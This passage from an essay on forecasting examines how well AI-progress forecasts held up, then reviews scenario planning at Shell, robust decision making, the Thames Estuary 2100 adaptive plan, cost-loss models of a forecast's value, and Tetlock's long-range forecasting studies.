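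Some forecasters ignored the upper limit on scores. A few predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, about the highest the tasks allow. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to keep rising steeply to around 90%, but the best model reached only 80.9%. Even combined, the models in Epoch AI's own tests have solved 87% of the problems.

Todd also admits he gave too little weight to further acceleration. The AI Digest forecasters made the same mistake with revenue. Many expected it to keep doubling or tripling each year, but combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025.

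That miss came partly from faster growth and partly from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, which removes nearly half of the error on a logarithmic scale.

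A poor baseline may also explain why people underestimated the use of AI at work. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown their panel an estimate of 2% for November 2024, which was later revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the figures are comparable and the midpoint is right, use grew by only about 40%, while forecasters expected it to double. They would then have overestimated growth even though they underestimated the level, but the revised range is too wide to be sure.

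Forecasters also misjudged what companies would report. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because skill at cyberattacks would bring scrutiny, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. In that case, they mainly underestimated how much models could help people without expertise.

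### Forecasts that held, and some that were too high

Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been little. In March 2025 Todd forecast rapid AI progress but expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Over a year or two, assuming a stable level works well for quantities as large and slow-moving as GDP. The accuracy of these forecasts is weaker evidence about how the assumption will do over ten years. It also doesn't show whether a forecaster understands AI, since someone who expected no AI progress would have made the same prediction.

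The AI Digest group overestimated public concern. Its median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters did worse on such questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. Revenue grew faster than this unusually optimistic group expected, so it is an exception to any general claim that AI becomes capable faster than it becomes useful.

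Company leaders have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September and marked four as missed, including three from heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Todd is less critical, saying that what leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. By that standard, they were less wrong than the superforecasters.

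The two verdicts differ partly because the predictions were vague. Anyone scoring Altman's prediction has to decide what counts as joining the workforce. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the similar passages in *AI 2027*, they found that coding agents had spread quickly in 2025, while general-purpose assistants had difficulty attracting users.

*AI 2027* was also too early, though by less than its critics expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo measured the pace of progress on each numerical prediction relative to the scenario, so a quantity advancing half as fast as predicted scores 50%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 12 months after publication would happen about 18 months after. They revised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave 70% to 90%.

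The overall figure depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. Averaging by category keeps a topic with many predictions from dominating, but there is no way to tell from the data which average is right.

Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in the model the project had meant to show, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve it published, which contained an error. Scores for AI's effect on software research fell behind mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimate of the effect at the start of 2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion against $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than the scenario predicted.

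*AI 2027* described the path its authors thought most likely. Delays can be much longer than early arrivals, so the most likely date usually comes before the median, and they should have expected events to run somewhat later than the scenario. A late-running scenario therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their forecasts were too early. Without a probability range, readers can't tell whether 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace is a good result or a poor one.

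Todd's revenue forecast may also prove too high. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026, so they would have to more than double it in five months to reach the forecast $225 billion by December. Their revenue is within Todd's range either way.

### How much the record can show

The results depend on which forecasts are scored. Benchmark designers choose problems that current models mostly fail, so scores have plenty of room to rise and forecasts of them can easily be too low. The Ledger records "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme in the other direction. Neither collection is a fair sample of what informed people expected.

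The errors a review can find also depend on when it is written. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecast of 75% for 2030 is proved too low as soon as a model scores 76%, while a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. A review written in 2026 will therefore find only the long-range forecasts that underestimated progress. The 2054 median is an example, since a forecast of 2028 could not yet have been shown to be too early.

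The misses are also less independent than they look. Outcomes were higher than most forecasters expected on all five of these measures: FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro (a test of competitive programming), the 80% time horizon, AI use at work and revenue. If the five were independent and the forecasts unbiased, this would happen about 3% of the time. If one underlying trend drives all of them, the chance is closer to 50%. The actual chance is somewhere between the two. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rise together, perhaps because they measure a common ability. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, which pushed many forecasts off in the same direction.

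This makes it hard to pick out good forecasters. Anyone who favoured the fastest available trend now has an excellent record, whether from skill or luck, but would have a terrible one if progress had returned to its earlier pace. Todd's results improved after 2025, when Todd stopped mixing the two trends. Learning could explain the improvement, but so could the faster trend continuing.

Short-range scores are also weak evidence of who is right about the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. People who gave later dates were very slightly more accurate, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter most.

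LEAP's experts disagree widely. Murphy and colleagues find that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts, and half from the uncertainty each expert expresses. A planner who sees only the median, or relies on one expert's range, misses much of that uncertainty. The panel's forecasts included the FrontierMath outcome that surprised the median expert, since nearly a quarter of the panel expected models to score at least 90% by 2030.

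## How exploratory foresight builds scenarios and tests plans

When experts disagree, as LEAP's do, planners can ask how a plan would fare if the minority turned out to be right, without having to settle the disagreement. Exploratory foresight offers several ways to do this. Scenario planners write a few contrasting stories and discuss them with the people who have to decide. In robust decision making, analysts test plans against thousands of simulated futures. With an adaptive pathway, planners start with one action and set in advance the conditions for switching to another.

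### Scenario planning at Shell

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that laid out its business six years ahead, from oil wells to petrol stations. Pierre Wack, the economist who led Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981, wrote that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". Oil projects take longer than six years, so Shell also studied what might happen further ahead. Those studies suggested that spare production capacity would soon run out and that exporting countries would then control the price of oil. The planning system had no way to represent such a change, and in 1971 Shell began to experiment with scenarios.

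Shell's first scenarios were not useful. At its French subsidiary, Wack and his colleagues built four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. The central planners then wrote four for the whole group, including one without surprises and one in which oil exporters tripled their taxes. The figures were reasonable, but managers did not know how to use the scenarios. Wack concluded that the planners had only quantified uncertainties everyone already knew about.

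The planners next separated what was uncertain from what was *predetermined*, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can tell that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days of the rain and Benares in about a week.

To find the equivalent in the oil market, they studied what each exporting country wanted. Oil companies' plans implied that Saudi Arabia would produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but the country could not usefully spend the income and would do better to leave the oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink within a decade. Wack concluded that no exporter had both the oil and the motive to keep raising output as fast as importers wanted. A sharp rise in prices was therefore predetermined, although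 its date, its size and governments' reactions remained uncertain.

In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios. In the first, a disruption to oil supplies came in 1975, and the scenarios differed in how the world responded. The second assumed there would be enough oil, to show managers what they had to believe if they expected business as usual. One of these scenarios needed what the planners called three miracles: large discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters happy to use up their reserves for money they could not spend, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough oil. If those chances were independent, the chance of even three regions all succeeding would be less than 3%.

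The presentation impressed top management, but no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on it. Wack concluded that a scenario has little effect unless it changes how managers picture their business. For the 1973 scenarios, the planners told each part of the company what the disruption would mean for it. The exploration division would lose most of its concessions, and refining and marketing would become a low-growth business. For managers who still wanted to expand, the planners added two "phantom" scenarios. In one, the disruption came five years late, roughly the time it takes to bring an oil facility into service. In the other, it came 15 years late, roughly the time it takes to pay the facility off. Shell used these to estimate how much it would lose by preparing for a crisis that did not come.

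The oil embargo began in October 1973.

### What Shell gained

Shell (2013) puts the financial gains from the 1973 scenarios in the billions of dollars, from decisions to sell or not replace refineries and other installations. This figure is hard to check because nobody knows what the managers would have done without the scenarios. The introduction to Wack's article also credits the scenarios with a well-timed sale of surplus oil in 1981, just before prices collapsed.

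Two other insiders, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), are less impressed. One had worked on Shell's scenario team and the other had been a Shell executive, so they had no obvious reason to play down the team's success. For *Living in the Futures*, they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the team and found "no solid examples" of Shell having anticipated developments better than other companies. They do think scenarios about a particular project or country improved decisions directly, while the global ones helped only indirectly.

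Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest oil price in Shell's January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. A year later, the official price of Saudi crude was $11.65. The planners were right about the direction, but their highest price was only about half the actual one. Wack wrote in 1985 that by 1973 the planners *knew* the disruption would happen. Yet in a May 1973 paper warning governments about an oil crisis, they still called their own scenario "an extreme assumption".

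The scenarios also contributed to at least one expensive mistake. Some early scenarios gave coal and nuclear power a much larger share of the world's energy, and Jefferson writes that this led Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor company in 1973. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the company's reactor profitably, and its partner bought Shell's half in 1981. Any estimate of the scenarios' financial benefit should subtract Shell's loss on that purchase.

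*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archives, gives a different account of the scenarios' purpose. Shell showed the first ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. It used later ones to counter the argument, made by both OPEC and environmentalists, that oil was a limited resource. On this reading, the scenarios were partly a means of persuasion. They may have persuaded people effectively, but that would not show that they improved Shell's own decisions.

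### Regret and robust plans

Shell's phantom scenarios measured *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The statistician L. J. Savage had made regret into a formal decision rule around 1950, and Lempert and colleagues built robust decision making on it. For plan j in future f,

regret(j, f) = result of the best plan in f − result of j in f

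The table applies this to an invented case, a company deciding how large a battery factory to build. It gives profit in millions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | Demand stalls | Demand grows steadily (likeliest) | Demand surges | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small factory | 40 (0) | 50 (70) | 60 (140) | 140 |
| Large factory | −60 (100) | 120 (0) | 200 (0) | 100 |
| Small factory with room to expand | 20 (20) | 100 (20) | 150 (50) | 50 |

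A company that plans for the most likely future will build the large factory and lose $60 million if demand stalls. The expandable factory isn't the best choice in any of the three futures, but its result is always within $50 million of the best. It is the robust plan because it does acceptably in all three. If demand grows steadily, as the company expects, the expandable factory will make $20 million less profit than the large one would.

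Whether the price is worth paying depends partly on the probabilities. If the chances of the three futures are 30%, 60% and 10%, the expandable factory earns more on average, $81 million against $74 million. If they are 20%, 60% and 20%, the large factory earns more, $100 million against $94 million. The expandable factory earns more on average whenever the chance of a stall exceeds 20% plus three-tenths of the chance of a surge. Managers who cannot agree on a full set of probabilities may still agree on whether the chance of a stall is above or below about one in four.

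Savage's rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, but it can give strange results. Suppose someone proposes a giant factory that would lose 300 if demand stalls, earn 60 if it grows steadily and earn 400 if it surges. The best possible result in a surge is now 400, so the expandable factory's largest regret rises to 250 and the large factory's to 200. The rule now favours the large factory, even though neither factory has changed and the giant one ties with the small one for the largest regret, at 340.

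Lempert and colleagues also note that the rule can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster, and that members of a group can manipulate the outcome by misstating how much weight they give to each future. The researchers therefore look for plans with small regret across a wide range of futures and under several definitions of success, rather than applying the rule mechanically. They then describe the futures in which even the best of these plans does badly.

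### Searching for futures that break a plan

With three plans and three futures, a manager can do this by hand. Robust decision making extends it to hundreds, thousands or millions of futures. Analysts and the people affected by a decision first list the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control and the measures different people would use to judge the result. They then build a computer model relating these. Given a plan and a set of assumptions, the model produces one possible future, and the analysts calculate the plan's regret in it. Next they search for the futures with large regret, look for what those have in common, and revise the plan.

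Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. They began with 16 fixed policies and 121 futures, which differed in how fast the world economy grew and how fast pollution per unit of output fell. One policy, which sped up that fall by one percentage point a year, looked robust when success was measured by human development in rich countries. When they measured success for the whole world and its environment instead, the policy failed badly in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell, and in many of those futures it was hardly better than doing nothing.

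None of the fixed policies was robust on all the measures. The researchers therefore added policies that set environmental milestones and adjusted the effort each year to meet them. The computer search found futures in which these also failed, so the researchers added a safety valve that relaxed the effort if it became too expensive. The new policy did well in nearly every future but failed in a few. The researchers brought in probabilities only at this stage, to ask how likely the bad futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. This is the same calculation as for the factory.

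Robalino and Lempert used an earlier version of the method in 2000 to compare carbon taxes alone with taxes plus subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they tested the policies in 1,611 futures consistent with the previous 50 years of data. The combination had lower regret unless new technologies spread easily or climate change did little damage. They then had a computer search for counterexamples during most of the time they spent writing the paper, and it found none.

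Comparing a few scenarios with a large number of futures can also show how little of the range the scenarios cover. Lempert and colleagues used their model to recreate three well-known scenarios for the century, called Conventional Worlds, Barbarization and Great Transitions. The names suggest very different outcomes, but the three sat close together on the map, and large areas of it had no scenario. The first two had the same basic rate of economic growth, and their rates of decline in pollution per unit of output differed by only half a percentage point. The scenarios also differed in ways the map did not show.

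The method's weak point is its model, because a search can find only futures that the model can produce. Lempert and colleagues think the most dangerous error is using too narrow a range of futures, and they advise analysts to include doubtful ones and remove them later if they prove impossible. But a single absurd future can determine a plan's largest regret and lead planners to pay for protection they don't need.

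The percentage of simulated futures in which a plan succeeds depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate. They could raise it by adding more futures in which the plan easily succeeds, so success in 90% of the simulated futures does not mean the plan has a 90% chance of success.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

The milestone policies did better than the fixed ones because they could change as the future became clearer. Adaptive pathways are plans built around such changes. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) starts from the idea that every action has an uncertain useful life. Each action eventually reaches an adaptation tipping point, when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets its objective. Planners work out the tipping point for each action and which other actions could follow it. They draw the possible sequences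 like an underground railway map, with transfer stations where one action can replace another. The finished plan consists of the first actions, the later options, and the signals for when to switch.

The tipping point is a condition with no fixed date, such as a certain rise in sea level, so planners can agree on it while disagreeing about how fast the sea will rise. They still have to allow for *lead time*, the time a preparation takes to become effective once begun. The *trigger*, the observable condition that starts the next action, therefore has to come well before the tipping point.

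Suppose a city's flood defences can cope with another 50 cm of sea-level rise and their replacement would take 25 years to plan and build. If the sea rises 5 mm a year, it will rise 12.5 cm during those 25 years, so the city can wait until the rise reaches 37.5 cm, which takes 75 years. At 15 mm a year, the sea will rise 37.5 cm during those 25 years, so the city has to start once the rise reaches 12.5 cm, in about eight years. If the city waits until 37.5 cm and the sea rises at the faster rate, the old defences will be inadequate for about 17 years before the new ones are ready. An adaptive plan therefore needs an upper limit on how fast conditions can change during the lead time, even though it doesn't need a forecast of when the tipping point will come.

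The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan that England's Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London from tidal flooding. Lead time was a serious concern because the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, came into operation in 1982, 29 years after the flood that prompted it. The plan's main estimate was a sea level rise of about 90 cm by 2100, but the agency made sure that London could adapt to as much as 2.7 metres.

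For the first few decades, the plan relies on maintaining and raising the existing defences and keeping land free for later works. The choice between improving the present barrier and building a new one can wait. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. It reviews them every five years and the whole plan every ten. After the first full review, it moved the deadline for raising the river defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It plans to choose the long-term option by 2040 and have it in place by 2070.

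Indicators can mislead, though. Engineers estimate that the barrier can sustain at most about 50 closures a year. It reached that number in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because of heavy rain upriver rather than high tides, and closed only once the next winter. An automatic trigger based on a single year would have started a very expensive project for the wrong reason, but one based on a long average would respond late. Forecasters face the same difficulty when they try to detect a break in a trend. Sea level is a relatively easy case because it changes slowly and people have measured it for a long time.

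Pathways can also fail because later officials don't follow the plan or someone builds on the land set aside. Keeping options open costs money every year, and the benefit may never come.

### Evidence from companies and experiments

Shell is only one company, and people remember it because its scenarios seemed to work. Rohrbeck and Kum's *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018) compares many companies. In 2008 they judged how much foresight each company needed, given how changeable its business was, and how well developed its foresight practices were. In 2015, the companies whose practices had matched their needs were 33% more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown three times as much.

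Because the researchers measured foresight seven years before the results, high profits in 2015 can't have paid for it. But the companies chose how much foresight to do, and well-managed companies may be more likely both to study the future and to make money. In that case, the foresight itself might contribute little. The comparison also leaves out companies that disappeared between 2008 and 2015. Wilkinson and Kupers cite an earlier survey by Rohrbeck and Schwarz, which found that foresight helped 77 large companies notice and interpret change. A survey is weaker evidence, because people who run a foresight programme have reasons to think well of it.

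Experiments avoid self-selection because researchers decide who gets the scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) asked experts in freight transport to judge long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The experts came to prefer more flexible investments, but the experiment did not support advocates' frequent claim that using several scenarios makes people less overconfident. In a study by Meissner and Wulf (2013), business students who used scenario planning were less easily swayed by the wording of a choice.

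Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario could worsen their demand forecasts and production decisions. All these experiments involved short tasks, so they can't show whether years of scenario work improve a company's decisions.

### Vivid stories and missing futures

People tend to judge a future more likely once they have imagined it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave better chances to the candidate it had imagined winning.

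Detail makes the problem worse because it can make a scenario more believable without making it more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe. A scenario links several such steps, so if it has five and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 33% chance.

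Scenario planners reply that they never claim a scenario is probable. Shell's planners aimed for plausible stories and avoided giving probabilities, and having several vivid stories should at least make managers less likely to fix on one. But managers assign probabilities themselves. Wilkinson and Kupers report that when Shell used three scenarios, managers were tempted to treat the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 Shell usually wrote two, which removed the middle scenario but covered fewer possible futures.

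Scenarios that leave out important futures are a more serious problem, because plans are never tested against those futures. *Ghost in a Shell* reports that Shell's scenario archives from before the late 1980s contain almost nothing about how burning fossil fuels affects the atmosphere. Jefferson dates the company's first study of the greenhouse effect to April 1986. For some 15 years, one of the best-resourced scenario teams in the world mostly left out what became the main long-term threat to its industry, though it did include other environmental concerns and a growing role for solar power.

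Even a more systematic approach can miss important changes. In 2007 Shell's planners built a detailed model of the world's energy markets. Within a few years, the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom and Germany's faster move away from nuclear power did not fit the model. But Wilkinson and Kupers point out that the planners had already used it to trace the effects of a deep recession. They could give executives scenarios for recession and recovery within days of Lehman Brothers' collapse in 2008.

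Defenders can fairly add that forecasts leave out more. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, argue that events that resemble past ones usually differ from them in subtle but important ways, and that some events have no precedent at all. Scenarios can include unprecedented events if somebody thinks of them, while a view of the future based only on past data can't. Lempert and colleagues tried to make it more likely that somebody would by asking a group of experts to invent surprises that broke with current trends, then testing their policies against each one.

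### Learning without a score

Nobody can score scenarios the way they score forecasts, so a team could work for decades without discovering that its methods don't help. The usual answer is that accuracy was never the aim. When people congratulated Shell's planners on getting the oil crisis right, one planner replied that they were not forecasters but "personal trainers". *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) similarly describes robust decision making as a way to improve decisions rather than predictions.

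That is a reasonable aim, but the method can still be tested, just as people can check whether a trainer's clients get fitter. Planners could record the range their scenarios cover for a few important quantities and later check whether the outcomes fell inside it. Shell's January 1973 scenarios would have failed this test on the price of oil. The test would need to penalise very wide ranges, or planners could pass it by including everything. They could also calculate the chosen plan's regret in the future that occurred, although one result is weak evidence about a plan meant for many futures.

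Either result takes years to get. Planners can check sooner whether scenarios change what their organisation does, because they only have to count the decisions that came out differently. According to the management magazine strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base real decisions on them. Wack's team counted changed decisions in the months after its 1972 presentation and found that two-thirds of Shell's decision centres had carried on as before.

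## When a forecast should guide a decision

Counting the decisions a forecast changes is also a good test of it, because even an accurate forecast has no value to someone who would have done the same without it. The value of a forecast is the expected loss from the best choice made without it, minus the expected loss from the choice made with it.

### When preparing pays

Meteorologists have worked with this idea for about a century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes their standard model, in which someone can either pay a cost C to protect against an event or do nothing and lose L if it happens. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection pays when

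p > C/L

The ratio C/L is often small. Studies that Richardson cites put it at 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. People with ratios like these should often protect themselves against events that probably won't happen.

Suppose an organisation has to decide whether to prepare for a technology that may arrive within three years, earlier than most people expect. Preparing costs $10 million and prevents all the harm. If the technology arrives early and the organisation is unprepared, it loses $100 million. Preparing therefore pays if the chance of an early arrival is above 10%.

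The current trend puts that chance at 3%, which seems to settle the matter. But the 3% is correct only if the trend lasts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the trend breaks, and that an early arrival then has a 60% chance. The total is

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 60% = 14.4%

The expected loss from doing nothing is now 14.4, so the organisation should prepare. Five-sixths of that loss comes from the case in which the trend breaks.

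Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same calculation to scientific arguments about catastrophes. In their example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the disaster happens if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They admit that the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw are both hard to estimate, but argue that crude estimates are enough to change how people should read such a report.

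The correction matters most when the original probability is low. It raised 3% to 14.4%, but the same allowance for a break in the trend would have raised 50% only to 52%.

### Four conditions

A forecast is worth something only if it could change the choice. Without more information, the organisation prepares and pays 10. Suppose a forecaster could say for certain whether the trend will break. In the 80% of cases where it holds, the organisation would not prepare and would lose 3 on average. In the other 20%, it would prepare and pay 10. The average cost would fall from 10 to 4.4, so this forecast is worth 5.6. A forecast that moved the probability from 14.4% to either 12% or 20% would be worth nothing, however accurate, because the organisation would prepare in both cases.

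The model also assumes that the choice doesn't affect the event, but governments often want to know how to make an event less likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials can't learn from a 20% forecast whether a given action would change that probability. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how a forecast date would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies.

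The forecaster also needs to have shown skill at the range the decision requires. For a yes-or-no warning, skill has two parts: the hit rate H, which is the share of events that the warnings catch, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of non-events that set off a warning. Someone who acts on every warning has an expected cost of

pHC + (1 − p)FC + p(1 − H)L

If H and F are equal, the warnings are no better than random and have no value. With the example's false-alarm rate of 4%, following the warnings costs less than preparing regardless only if they catch at least 37% of early arrivals.

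The skill a forecast needs depends on who is using it. Richardson examined forecasts of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value.

A good record on short-range forecasts doesn't establish skill at long-range ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on precise questions about next year can still be badly calibrated on vague questions about the distant future. Forecasts of AI benchmark scores are consistent with this, since they were better one year ahead than five.

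The decision-maker must also be able to survive the forecast's errors. Average cost is a sensible guide for someone who makes many similar choices, but a single large loss might bankrupt the organisation. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a month of daily frost warnings, with a 1-in-30 chance of frost each day and a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. To minimise the average loss, the forecaster should accept false alarms on 8% of frost-free days, and the warnings then catch just under half of the frosts. To limit unusually large monthly losses, the forecaster should accept false alarms on 23% of those days, and the warnings then catch about three-quarters of the frosts.

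False alarms can also make people less likely to act on later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled this effect and found that it can be better to set the warning threshold higher than the cost-loss ratio. The risk of losing people's trust is therefore a reason to wait for a higher probability, although the risk of ruin is a reason to act on a lower one.

Lastly, an organisation should act on a forecast now only if waiting isn't the better choice. Forecasts usually improve as the predicted date gets closer. If preparations take two years and the event can't happen for five, the organisation can wait three years and decide with better information.

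Suppose that in a year it will be clear whether the trend has broken. If preparations begun then would always be ready in time, waiting would cut the expected cost from 10 to 4.4. But if the trend breaks, the technology may arrive before they are ready. If x is the fraction of early arrivals after a break for which preparations are late, the expected cost of waiting is 4.4 + 12x, and preparing now is cheaper once x is above about 47%. Waiting is also less attractive when the data are noisy, because a break may then take years to show.

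### Paying for the chance to wait

An organisation can also do part of the work now so that it can finish quickly later. Suppose it spends 3 immediately on designs, contracts and monitoring, and another 8 if it gets a warning. The total of 11 is slightly more than the cost of preparing all at once, but it will probably never have to spend the 8. If w is the chance that the warning of an early arrival comes in time, the expected cost is

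3 + 0.144 × [8w + 100(1 − w)]

With a 70% chance of a timely warning, this comes to about 8.1, compared with 10 for full preparation and 14.4 for none. If the chance is below about 56%, full preparation has the lower expected loss.

This calculation leaves out false alarms, each of which would cost 8. If false alarms occurred in a fraction f of the futures with no early arrival, they would add about 6.8f to the expected cost. At a 70% chance of timely warning, the staged plan would remain cheaper than full preparation until f reached about 27%.

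The 70% is itself a forecast of how well the organisation would notice and respond to a change. An organisation that has never tested its monitoring has little basis for the number. It can improve its estimate by running drills, or by checking how early the same signals would have appeared before past surprises.

### How far ahead anyone has shown skill

Few long-range forecasts have a usable track record. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, reviewed historical forecasts and found that many of the long-range ones were too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast cannot be checked if nobody still reliably measures the quantity when the date arrives.

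Skill at forecasting world politics seems to fade quickly as the events get further away. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, write that even the best forecasters are hard to tell from random guessers on events three to five years away. Tetlock, a psychologist who has run forecasting tournaments since the 1980s, later reported an exception.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people to forecast events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion as evidence. Another set, asked only in 1997, was about secessions and changes to national borders. The last of the 25-year forecasts could be scored in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues,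 2023) reports the results.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists did better than the other forecasters. They also beat a benchmark that always predicted the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, both groups beat the benchmark, but the specialists did no better than the others.

A follow-up commentary by the same researchers, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), measures how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

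| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders and secession | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were almost as good at 25 years as at 5. According to the commentary, someone who acted whenever the specialists gave at least a 30% chance within five years would have caught 82% of the cases, with a false-alarm rate of 4%.

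These numbers rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and only Pakistan did so within five years of a forecast. The 82% therefore probably means that nine of the 11 specialists surveyed in 1997 gave Pakistan at least 30%. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy ones from a placid period, and chose them to give forecasters a fair chance.

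The political scientist Daniel Treisman, responding to the study, suggested that long-range forecasting works where causes operate regularly. Specialists can check whether a country has certain technical means and motives it needs to build a nuclear weapon, whereas borders change for many different local reasons. Treisman also suggested that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to forecast over the long range than the short. If he is right, the length of a forecast matters less than whether the process stays stable. But the researchers deliberately picked variables that change in fewer than a quarter of cases over 25 years, so their results provide little evidence about technologies that change greatly every year.

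People also make errors when they convert a short-range forecast into a long-range one. If an event has a constant 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this rule implies. An organisation that scales up a short-range risk by intuition will probably underestimate the long-range risk.

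A good record on ordinary events is weak evidence of skill at predicting a catastrophe that hasn't yet occurred. In 1997 the study's nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the other participants said 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had.

### Can doubt about a model have a probability?

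The worked example assumed a 20% chance that the trend would break. Nobody could show that this number is right, and researchers disagree about whether to use such numbers at all.

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, say that doubt about a model can itself be given a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, give the example of the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't determine all the probabilities but still advises policymakers to maximise expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a practical reason for using rough estimates. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. People can't avoid choosing when doing nothing is one of the options, and they have only rough estimates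 to guide them.

The arithmetic also supports the Bayesian view that only the average probability matters in a single choice by expected cost. If the organisation thinks the chance of a break is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, the average is 20% and the total is still 14.4%. Being unsure about the probability does, however, make further information more valuable.

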